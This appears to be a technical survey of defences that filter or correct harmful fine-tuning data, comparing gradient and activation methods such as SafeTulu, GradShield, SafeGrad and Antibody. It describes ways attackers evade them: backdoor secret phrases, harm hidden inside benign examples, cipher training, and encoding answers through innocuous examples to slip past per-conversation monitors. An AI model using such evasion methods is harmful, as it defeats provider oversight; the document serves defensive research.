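Customers' files may be small, but the datasets developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant contain around a million examples, too many to store a full gradient for each. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe a compressed version called SimpleLoRIF, which they released in October 2026.

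Before multiplying the incoming activations by the error signals to get a weight matrix's gradient, SimpleLoRIF uses fixed random matrices to shrink both to 32 numbers per token. Adding up the products over all tokens then gives a grid of only 32 by 32 numbers, and random shrinking of this kind roughly preserves dot products. Next, it approximates the grid by the product of two lists, u and v, of 32 numbers each, which cuts storage from 1,024 numbers per matrix to 64. The similarity of two examples is

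s = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

summed over the matrices in use.

The biggest saving comes from computing gradients for only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the repeated units it is built from. Backpropagation starts at the output, so it can stop after four blocks. In a trial on mathematics data, this ran far faster than using every block and still predicted fairly well which test questions a model would learn to answer, with an AUC of 0.684. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65, and six or eight improved little on four.

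If each block has seven large matrices, as in Llama-2, an example takes up about 1,800 numbers. Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used open dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. They computed the gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues compared each Tulu 3 example with 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset, grouped into clusters, and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples with the highest scores. They call the remaining data SafeTulu. They trained four models on it, three times each, and attacked them with GCG's adversarial strings. The table gives the average attack success rates.

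| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that SafeTulu reduces attack success by "up to 22%", which is a relative drop for Qwen, equal to 10.7 percentage points. The relative drop is larger for Llama 3.1 8B, at 40%, but that is only 4.7 points, and removing random examples achieved 2 of those. Under ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, the rates fell by 3 to 7 points and stayed between 36% and 43%. SafeTulu therefore makes these models somewhat harder to break, but they are still easy to break.

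The filter did little harm to the models' capabilities. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 29.3% to 31.6% on a test of general knowledge and fell from 68.5% to 67.5% on school mathematics. Olmo lost 0.8 points on the knowledge test. Qwen seemed to gain 6.4 points on harder mathematics, but removing random examples instead raised its score by 4.9 points, so most of that gain did not depend on using gradients to choose which examples to remove. Refusal rates on harmless prompts rose or fell by less than 4 points.

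SafeTulu's advantage over the language-model judge may be partly an artefact. The judge graded every example from 0 to 5 for safety, and when it had to choose among examples with equal grades, it chose at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of nearly every mathematics, coding and science collection in Tulu 3. Such even rates suggest that it had run out of examples it considered unsafe and filled most of its quota by lot. With Llama 3.2 1B, Reddy and colleagues also tried other quotas:

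| Share removed | Judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 10%, the difference between the two is small enough that it could be chance. SimpleLoRIF keeps helping up to 20%, which is evidence that it finds damaging examples the judge misses, but the benefit is gone at 40%.

The reversal may have happened because the filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that teach the model to refuse. One of the removed examples in the paper is a plain refusal of a request for illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers and doesn't subtract their similarity to safe ones, so a refusal can score high because it has the same subject as theirs. He and colleagues' second reference was meant to prevent this mistake. Their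 method still did worse in this comparison, perhaps because it reads only ten tokens, or because Reddy and colleagues built its references from a broad mix of harms. He and colleagues had used ten examples of one kind and suspected that mixing kinds would add noise.

The other removals are harder to interpret. Within a collection of mathematics solutions that use Python, the filter was 1.7 times as likely to remove those with error messages, and also tended to remove word problems and short coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues propose that direct answers may teach a model the habit of complying immediately, but they call these patterns suggestive and haven't tested them by removing one kind of example at a time.

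### Tracing misbehaviour back to insecure code

Reddy and colleagues also tried a much harder problem, emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from two models that had developed it after training on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral. Then they checked whether the gradients of those answers were more like the gradients of the 6,000 insecure programs in the training data than those of 6,000 matching secure ones.

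The gradients separated the two sets of programs for Mistral, with an AUC of 0.865, but only weakly for Qwen, at 0.604. No program in either set mentions the subjects of the harmful answers, so for Mistral at least, the gradients show a connection between the programs and those answers that isn't visible in the text.

The connection appeared only after the models had trained on insecure code. When Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with the same models before that training, the AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, so a provider that screened the file in advance would have learned almost nothing. The method might still help an investigator who already has a misbehaving model and wants to know which data caused it.

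The investigator would also need to use the right model. Mistral's gradients still worked on Qwen's harmful answers, with an AUC of 0.832, but Qwen's gradients on Mistral's answers gave 0.247, so they mostly ranked secure code as more suspicious than insecure code. In SafeTulu, by contrast, a tiny Qwen model chose data that helped models from other families. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the link between insecure code and general malice is more indirect, and so depends more on the particular model.

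### GradShield

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, designed a filter for fine-tuning APIs, where a few bad examples may be mixed into an ordinary file. Their paper, from May 2026, measures the model's safety on one harmful prompt by how much it prefers "I", the usual start of a refusal, to "Sure":

S = z(I) − z(Sure)

where z is the number the model gives each token before turning these numbers into probabilities. The score of a training example x is then

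score(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S

Training moves the weights against ∇L(x), so a positive score means training on x would lower S and make refusal less likely. Hu, Huang and colleagues also adjust ∇L(x) as the training algorithm would.

The difference between two of these numbers equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so GradShield's score is similarity to the gradient for "Sure" minus similarity to the gradient for "I". He and colleagues' method uses the same subtraction, but GradShield does it with one-word answers and a single prompt. One prompt seems to be enough, since scores from single prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others.

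GradShield also has to decide how many examples to remove without knowing how many are bad. It works in stages:

1. Train on the whole file and test the result for safety. If the model passes, stop.
2. Otherwise, score every example using the original model, and fit a bell curve to the scores. The cutoff is two standard deviations above the mean. If two overlapping bell curves fit much better than one, the cutoff goes between the two groups.
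3. Remove everything above the cutoff, train the original model again and repeat the tests. If the model is still unsafe, lower the cutoff, and if it has become bad at the customer's task, raise it.

Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training over the file. If training normally makes four passes, scoring adds about 25% to the training time, and training again adds more.

In the main experiments, Hu, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogues with summaries, mixed with 100 bad examples of one of three kinds. The last column uses examples like those of Qi and colleagues, which contain nothing harmful but train the model to always obey. The figures are attack success rates, where any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success.

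| Defence | Harmful answers | Toxic conversations | "Always obey" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Adding 100 safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The last column shows the strongest result. Llama Guard reads the text and misses many examples that contain no harmful text, whereas GradShield catches enough of them to keep the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning. The model's summaries were as good as they were without a defence. GradShield also worked on three other models, with attack success rates of 0% or 1%. When an attacker tried to fool it by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this", the attack success rate was 7%, compared with 100% without a defence.

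Files with more harmful data need more rounds of filtering. When half the file was harmful, the attack success rate was 26% after one round and 1% after two. When 90% was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds, and a sensible provider would reject the file.

The weakest part of the procedure is its first stage. GradShield computes no gradients if the trained model passes the safety test, and Hu, Huang and colleagues exclude attacks designed to pass it. A model trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret phrase would therefore reach the customer without any gradient screening. The original model also has to be safe. When the researchers scored examples with a model already trained on harmful data, the filter stopped separating good examples from bad.

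### Where activations did better

GradShield's bad examples looked nothing like dialogue summaries, so separating them may have been fairly easy. Finding the damaging part of an ordinary dataset, in which nobody has planted anything, is harder. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on this task in *DataShield*. For each filter, they took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% it ranked as most dangerous, and fine-tuned on the rest with LoRA. Their own filter, also called DataShield, finds the direction in which a model's activations differ between complying with harmful requests and refusing them, then measures how far each training reply would push the model that way. The table gives attack success rates on one set of harmful requests.

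| Filter | Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 62% | 81% | 62% |
| GradSafe | gradients | 58% | 79% | 60% |
| He and colleagues' score | gradients | 52% | 72% | 60% |
| LARF | activations | 40% | 50% | 35% |
| DataShield | activations | 33% | 47% | 27% |

Before fine-tuning, the rates were about 10%, so no filter came close to preserving the models' safety. The two filters that use activations clearly did best. One is the team's own, but the other, LARF, comes from another group and did nearly as well. The paper also reports Dolly results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5, but some rows for the two models are identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.

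GradSafe did particularly badly. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GradSafe ranked as most dangerous, the attack success rate was 9%, compared with 43% for the 1,000 it ranked as safest and 26% for random examples. GradSafe replaces every reply with "Sure", so it ignores the part of the example that weakens the model's safety. These results don't support Xie and colleagues' suggestion that GradSafe could also screen fine-tuning data.

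In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (October 2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues report even worse results for gradients with respect to the weights. They mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 from Alpaca, fine-tuned three models on the mixture and collected harmful answers. Every method had to rank the training examples by how much they had contributed to each answer. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.05.

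| Method | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, which also estimate the curvature of the loss | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| TracIn, a plain dot product of gradients | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| TracIn with normalised gradients | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| LESS, cosine similarity of compressed gradients | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RepT, their own method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

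Li and colleagues attribute much of the failure to reply length. A gradient is an average over the tokens of a reply, and short replies tend to have gradients with larger norms, so a dot product gives them higher scores whatever they contain. Normalising the gradients therefore helps. He and colleagues had run into the same problem. Long replies cause a different problem, which *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports: the many ordinary tokens in a long unsafe answer obscure the signal from the few harmful ones.

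RepT joins two lists of numbers from one layer of the model and compares examples by the cosine similarity of their joined lists. The first list is the activations at the last token of the prompt. The second is a gradient with respect to the activations at the first token of the reply, and describes how those activations would have to change to make that reply more likely. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of Llama-2 7B, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours.

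A perfect score is still some reason to suspect the test. The harmful examples and the prompts behind the harmful answers all came from the same collection. The activations at the end of a prompt probably reveal that it is a harmful request, so RepT could do well by matching harmful prompts with each other. Li and colleagues found that both lists contribute and work best together, but they didn't test harmless-looking examples, whose prompts contain no sign of harm. GradShield has better evidence on examples of that kind.

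The two papers got different results even though they drew their openly harmful examples from the same collection. One likely reason is that GradShield scores data with the original model, which still refuses, while Li and colleagues traced answers from models that had already learned to give them. Once a model has learned an example, its loss on that example is low and the gradient is small, which leaves little to compare. GradShield also uses only the choice between two first words, which avoids most of the noise from long answers. Gradients with respect to the weights can therefore work for filtering data before training but be poor at identifying the responsible examples afterwards, although the insecure-code results for Mistral went the other way. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, gives some support to filtering. In one of its settings, removing the 30 examples that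 LESS ranked as most harmful made the retrained model safer than removing those picked by WildGuard, a text classifier.

### Harm hidden inside a harmless example

All these filters keep or drop whole examples. An attacker can exploit this by hiding harmful material inside an otherwise useful example, which then teaches the model both the customer's task and the harmful behaviour. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that two text classifiers blocked far fewer harmful items when they were embedded in this way.

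They didn't test gradient filters, but filters that give each example a single score should also work less well. If the harmful and harmless parts of an example had gradients of equal length at right angles, the cosine similarity between the whole example's gradient and a purely harmful reference would be 0.71, and it would fall further as the harmless part grew. He and colleagues' score uses only the first ten tokens of a reply, which might not include any of the harmful part.

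The defence that An and colleagues proposed in June 2026 works on single tokens, and it weakens parts of the training update instead of removing data. It needs two extra copies of the model, one safe and one that the provider has deliberately trained on harmful data. For each token of a training reply, it compares the probabilities that the two copies give it. With the settings in the paper, the token's share of the update is multiplied by roughly

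weight = min(1, 2p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)))

If both copies give a token a probability of 0.3, the weight is 1 and the model learns it normally. If the safe copy gives it 0.01 and the unsafe one 0.6, the weight is about 0.03, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The method finds harmful tokens using only these probabilities, without comparing gradients.

| Model | Hidden in mathematics: ordinary training | With the defence | Hidden in summaries: ordinary training | With the defence |
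|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 42.2% | 1.3% | 77.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.2% | 33.3% | 83.3% | 40.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5% | 42.0% | 90.0% | 75.4% |

These attack success rates are lower than those of the two rival defences in the paper, but most are still far too high for a provider to accept. When the harmful examples stood alone, the same defence kept the rate below 4% on all three models, so hiding the harm clearly helps the attacker. The defence reduced performance on the customer's task only slightly, by at most 2.6 points in these experiments.

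The defence also depends on what the unsafe copy has learned. If an attacker uses a kind of harm that the unsafe copy wasn't trained on, both copies may give the harmful tokens similar probabilities, and the model will learn them like any others.

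## Correcting the training update during fine-tuning

A provider that suspects a customer's file contains harmful examples can train on it anyway and correct the updates. Three methods for doing this are SafeGrad, Antibody and the token-weighting defence by An and colleagues. SafeGrad compares each update with one that would preserve safety and removes the part that conflicts. Antibody reduces the influence of suspicious examples. Like the data filters, SafeGrad uses the link between gradient similarity and harm, but it repeats the comparison at every training step, so the result doesn't go out of date.

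### Gradient surgery

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the provider has a small, trusted set of harmful requests that the original model handles safely. At each step, the provider computes the gradient g on a batch of the customer's data and a second gradient, a, on a batch of trusted requests. The loss behind a measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. If g · a is negative, training on the customer's batch would increase that loss, so SafeGrad subtracts from g its component along a:

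g′ = g − [(g · a) / ‖a‖²] a

If g · a isn't negative, g′ is g. The final update uses g′ + ρa, where ρ (normally 1) sets how strongly the update pulls the model back towards the original.

Suppose g = (2, −4) and a = (3, 4). Their dot product is −10 and ‖a‖² is 25, so g′ = g + 0.4a = (3.2, −2.4). With a learning rate of 0.01, the rule for small training steps gives these changes in the two losses:

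| Gradient used for the update | Vector | Change in safety loss | Change in customer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, ordinary training | (2, −4) | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| g + a, no surgery | (5, 0) | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| g′, surgery only | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | −0.16 |
| g′ + a, SafeGrad | (6.2, 1.6) | −0.25 | −0.06 |

Surgery alone keeps most of the progress on the customer's task and doesn't harm safety. The full SafeGrad update equals g + 1.4a, so surgery amounts to adding just enough extra safety gradient to cancel the conflict.

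Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful and the rest taught it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Each defence that needed safety examples got 100. The table shows the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe, and the average accuracy on the reviews.

| Method | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Accuracy |
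|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.9 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Lisa, alternates between customer and safety data | 13.1 | 36.5 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeInstr, mixes safety examples into the file | 3.1 | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| BESA, teaches a secret trigger for refusals | 5.0 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 93.6 |
| PTST, adds a safety instruction after training | 3.7 | 13.6 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

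SafeGrad outperforms the other defences at the higher harmful shares, where they fail. It also worked on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with averages of 2.9% and 5.8%. When the customer's task was school mathematics, the model scored 66.2% with SafeGrad and 60.0% after ordinary training. SafeGrad may help the model learn, or may only help it keep skills it already had.

It's less clear how much of this is due to the surgery. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, the component that surgery removes is only a twentieth as long as the gradient. SafeGrad also adds a full batch of safety training at every step, whereas safety examples make up only about an eleventh of SafeInstr's data. The main experiments don't include a run with the same safety loss but no surgery, which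 would settle the question.

SafeGrad's results depend on the choice of safety loss. With only ten safety examples, 4.6% of answers were unsafe when SafeGrad trained the model to match the original model's full range of predictions, but 31.5% were unsafe when it trained on standard refusals. Matching the full predictions takes more resources because the provider has to run the original model alongside the new one. Yi and colleagues measured resource use as GPU memory multiplied by time. By that measure, the full version used 3.8 times as much as ordinary training, and the refusal version used about twice as much. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the refusal version left 11.7% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.4% for the full version.

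Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested SafeGrad on harmless data using *SafeTune*, their software library for comparing such defences. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on legal text, its average refusal rate on seven safety tests was 51.9% with ordinary training and 93.6% with SafeGrad. For Llama 3.2 3B trained on code, the rates were 13.6% and 89.0%. Several other methods, including Lisa, barely improved on ordinary training.

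These are single runs, and oddly, the model refused more often than the original Llama 3.1 8B, which refused only 80.3% of the time. A method that pulls a model back towards the original shouldn't do that. The paper also labels some of these results "SafeGrad/Vaccine", after a different defence, so they may not measure the method Yi and colleagues describe.

### Giving harmful examples less weight

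*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts before the customer uploads anything. Ordinary safety tuning makes harmful answers improbable, and improbable answers tend to have large gradients, so a few harmful examples can change the model a lot. Antibody's first stage trains the model to refuse while also flattening the loss on harmful answers, so that a small change to the weights can't reduce it much. This is roughly the same as making the gradients of harmful examples small. The provider also simulates a small step of harmful training and trains the model to keep refusing after it.

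The second stage takes place during the customer's fine-tuning. For each example in a batch, the provider compares how likely the model finds the customer's reply with how likely it finds a stock refusal:

r = ln [p(reply | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt)]

It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 across the batch:

weight = e^(r/τ) / Σ e^(rⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ = 1, three harmless examples with scores of 2, 2 and 1 and a harmful one with a score of −3 would get weights of 42%, 42%, 15% and 0.3%. Ordinary training would give each 25%.

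However, the weights are only relative, so in a batch of four harmful examples with equal scores, each would still get 25% and the second stage would offer no protection. A file containing only harmful examples would produce such batches, but the experiments don't test harmful shares above 25%. The example also shows a drawback for the customer, because a harmless reply to which the model assigns a low probability gets less weight, even though it may be the one the model most needs to learn.

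The main experiments used Llama-2 7B, and 20% of the customer's data was harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after training on four tasks, and the average score on those tasks. Booster is an earlier defence that resembles Antibody's first stage.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Mathematics | General instructions | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 | 62.6 |
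| Lisa | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 61.0 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 63.5 |

Antibody nearly eliminates harmful answers on the first three tasks but does much worse on general instructions, where Lisa beats it. Its task score there is also lower than that of ordinary training, 58.1 against 61.4. The general-instructions model made 100 passes through the data instead of 20, but that alone doesn't explain the result, since Antibody kept harmful answers below 10% after 100 passes on mathematics. A more likely reason is that general requests and their answers look more like harmful ones, so the weights separate them less well. If so, customers who want a general assistant would get the least protection.

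In an experiment on mathematics that added Antibody's parts one at a time, flattening the loss reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0% and raised accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%. Adding the weights cut harmful answers to 4.4% but lowered accuracy to 13.8%. Adding the simulated attack as well cut harmful answers to 1.2% and raised accuracy to 15.1%. Antibody kept harmful answers below 1% on Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

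Both papers take their safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts from versions of the same collection, BeaverTails, so they provide little evidence about kinds of harm that the provider didn't anticipate. The "always obey" examples of Qi and colleagues would probably get past Antibody's weights, because their prompts are harmless and give the model no reason to refuse. SafeGrad might do better, since it checks how an update affects refusals, but training the model to misbehave only after a secret phrase might cause little conflict on the trusted requests.

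### Whether safety has directions of its own

Some related defences go further than SafeGrad and try to find a subspace, a fixed set of directions in the weights, that contains the model's safety behaviour, but they use it differently. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) freezes the safety-related components and trains the others. SafeLoRA, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, instead projects updates onto the safety subspace if they stray too far from it. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises movement away from the direction of safety tuning and reports reducing harmful behaviour by up to 7.6%. In the SafeTune comparison, AsFT was among the methods that barely beat ordinary training.

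The main objection is that no such subspace exists. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested for one in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They subtracted each raw model's weights from those of its safety-tuned version and took the directions in which the two differed most. If those directions were specific to safety, removing them from a later update should reduce harm more than usefulness.

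The researchers fine-tuned the models on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed parts of the resulting weight update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and removing the supposed safety directions worked no better than removing random ones. Fine-tuning had raised Qwen2.5 7B's mathematics score by seven points and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping half of the update's directions preserved only one of the seven points but nearly half of the added harm. The smallest Qwen model did better, keeping 8 of 13 points and about two fifths of the added harm.

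Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the subspaces of updates from useful and harmful training overlapped more with each other than either did with that of the original safety-tuning update. When they trained a version of the model only on safe answers, the subspace of its update overlapped most with that of the update from useful training.

This is good evidence against removing a fixed subspace after training, but it has less bearing on SafeGrad. Turning a raw model into an assistant teaches it much more than safety, so the difference between the two unsurprisingly contains general skills. Overlap between subspaces also doesn't account for signs. The updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) lie in the same plane, but only the second conflicts with a safety gradient of (0, 1). SafeGrad only requires that some update helps the customer without raising the safety loss, which is possible even if safety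 has no region of its own.

Defenders of the subspace idea reply with measurements of gradients. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety gradients occupy only a few directions, while gradients for useful tasks spread over many more and often oppose the safety gradients. The paper says that one example is enough to estimate the main safety direction, and that removing the conflicting parts of each update preserves nearly all of a model's safety, even under attack. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also found that the gradient from a single safety example closely resembles the average over many.

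Both sides' measurements can be right, because a small set of directions can matter for safety and still be useful for other things. Refusals are stock replies, so their gradients should have a lot in common. The gradient results show that safety depends on few directions, so checking whether an update conflicts with them takes little compute. But the results don't show that safety is separate from the model's other abilities, and Ponkshe and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it is.

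### Whether a safe update stays safe

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They argue that training can start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and still bend into them after the first step. This could help explain why harmless data weakens refusals even though Yi and colleagues measured hardly any conflict between its gradient and safety.

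For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and s, that both start at zero. The customer's task needs x, and s affects safety. The customer's loss near the start is ½(x − 1)² + xs, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Steps taken | Weights (x, s) | Gradient of the customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.10, 0) | (−0.90, 0.10) |
| 2 | (0.19, −0.01) | (−0.82, 0.19) |
| 3 | (0.27, −0.03) | (−0.76, 0.27) |
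| 4 | (0.35, −0.06) | (−0.71, 0.35) |

The first gradient doesn't touch s, so a check at the start would find nothing wrong. But moving x changes the slope in the direction of s, and s begins to drift. In general, after a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2) H g

where g is the initial gradient and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If g has no component in the safety directions but Hg does, the drift into them grows with t². Near a well-tuned model, the loss of safety grows with the square of the drift, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

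The argument counts against methods that score examples once, filter them, and then train normally. It also fits the earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that fine-tuning on even the harmless examples that conflict least with safety raises the attack success rate above 50%.

Springer and colleagues also say that projecting updates away from safety directions gives only temporary protection. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it describes training without any projection. In the toy model, removing the s part of every gradient would keep s at exactly zero, whatever the curvature of the loss. Projection fails only if the safety directions rotate as the weights change, and Springer and colleagues accept that continually updated projections could follow them. SafeGrad recomputes its safety gradient at every step. It has to, because the model starts out identical to the original, where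 the safety loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so SafeGrad can only respond once the model has begun to drift.

The experiments provide limited support for the theory. In two models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, the sensitivity of safe answers was concentrated in a few directions. When the researchers trained every weight, a score for how far the update moved in those directions mostly distinguished damaging datasets from mild ones, but the score didn't work well for LoRA. They couldn't measure the bending effect itself because it would have taken too much computation. Fine-tuning also didn't always cause damage. On a scale from 1 to 5, the larger model's harmfulness was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

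Springer and colleagues call for defences that take curvature into account. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes one, though it repairs a model after fine-tuning rather than during it. The method uses second-order information to raise the loss on harmful inputs while trying to preserve performance on the customer's task.

### The provider has to run the training

SafeGrad and the second stage of Antibody require the provider to control each weight update and have examples or refusals to compare it with. SafeGrad also needs a copy of the original model. A company running a fine-tuning API has all of this, and the customer can't switch the correction off, but someone who trains a downloaded model can use the ordinary update instead. Antibody's first stage changes the model before release, so that change would remain in a downloaded copy. The mathematics experiment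 didn't test that whole stage on its own, but flattening the loss without the simulated attack left 13% of answers harmful.

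## Where a model's own gradients fail as a safeguard

GradSafe gets its signal from the model's refusals, and Xie and colleagues found that it did only a little better than guessing on a Llama-2 7B model without safety tuning. A detector of this kind may therefore weaken when the refusals it is supposed to back up weaken.

### When the refusals are gone

This failure matters most for a fine-tuning service, where a customer's training can remove a model's refusals and the provider then runs the damaged model. If that model complies with nearly everything, the gradient at its output is about the same for harmful and harmless prompts, and only the activations can still separate them.

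No one seems to have published a test of GradSafe on a model whose refusals were deliberately removed, but the closest results suggest it would perform poorly. GradShield could no longer separate good training examples from bad when its scores came from a model already trained on harmful data. GradSafe itself missed almost every jailbreak on Vicuna 13B, whose refusals are weak even without tampering.

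### Running the detector on a frozen copy

The obvious remedy is to compute every gradient on a frozen copy of the original safety-tuned model. Customers can then change the model that answers their prompts without changing the copy that checks them.

The extra memory depends on how the provider fine-tunes. With LoRA, switching off the adapter gives back the original model, so the provider doesn't need a second set of weights. If training changes every weight, the provider needs a separate copy of the original, which takes up as much memory as the fine-tuned model. But the check depends only on the prompt, so a single frozen copy (or several, if traffic is heavy) can serve all customers whose models started from the same original.

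Computing the gradient adds the larger overhead, about three seconds and 50 GB of memory on Llama 3 8B. A provider could use a much smaller frozen model as the detector, but a small model may fail to decipher a disguised request that the main model can follow.

A frozen copy should work well against a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase. The prompt still contains the harmful request in plain words, and the phrase has no special effect on the copy, so the copy should still tend to refuse.

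A detector that reads the original model's gradients works poorly when the customer has taught the model something new. After one attack trained a model to communicate in a cipher, Egler and colleagues sent an enciphered request for bomb-making instructions to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original replied that the message looked scrambled and asked for clarification, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. A gradient computed on the original model probably wouldn't have revealed the harm either, because that model couldn't read the cipher.

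The copy also doesn't help against ordinary jailbreaks. At best, it restores GradSafe's performance on the original model, where most of the jailbreaks GradSafe flagged would have failed anyway.

### When someone else has the weights

Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can simply leave a gradient detector out, because it is a separate program that runs beside the model.

Developers have tried to build protection into the weights instead, so that it survives further training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that researchers usually test such defences against an attacker who does a fixed amount of training, although someone who holds the weights can keep training. A defence that survives 500 steps may therefore fail after 5,000.

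The best response is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biological threats. But this protects against misuse of particular kinds of knowledge, not against harmful requests in general, and it doesn't use gradients.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could run a gradient detector on its customers' prompts. This would protect against misuse on that company's computers, though a determined customer could switch hosts or download the model. Whether a detector can help depends on who runs the model, so it can protect a hosted model or a fine-tuning API even if the weights are public.

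If a provider uses a frozen copy of an unmodified open-weight model as its detector, attackers can download the same model and compute the same gradients. A provider that wants to keep its detector private should run it on a model that no one else has.

### Harm spread over many items

Neither question in the hot-wiring example at the start is harmful alone, so a detector that judges each separately can't catch the user without also flagging honest people who ask about old cars. Even when the provider had all the messages in one conversation, GradSafe did no better than chance at detecting jailbreaks that escalated gradually.

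In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) call a defence pointwise if it judges each training example, or each later conversation, separately. They argue that an attacker can get past any such defence with a fine-tuning file in which every example is harmless and is also something the original model might well have written.

The argument assumes that providers allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify a threatening message, and that a model can answer most requests in several equally ordinary ways. The choice among ordinary answers can carry information, just as a thousand coin tosses can encode a message although no single toss is unusual. A pointwise detector checks each example separately and gives the same result whoever uploaded it, so it can't flag these examples without also flagging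 honest customers' data.

Davies and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. After training, GPT-4o chose the expected answer to 98.4% of 61 new multiple-choice questions about making explosives. They then added monitors that checked each conversation for forbidden content and for anything suspicious, and counted every flagged answer as a failure. The score fell to 96.7% for one attack and 82.0% for the other. With the same monitors, the scores for two older attacks that relied on codes fell much further, from 90.2% to 34.4% and from 62.3% to 16.4%.

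This is good evidence that pointwise monitoring has a gap, but the attack is a slow way to get help from a model. Choosing one of four answers conveys at most two bits of information, and Davies and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers. They don't consider this the most practical attack. An attacker who only wants a compliant model has much easier options, some of which still get past the screening.

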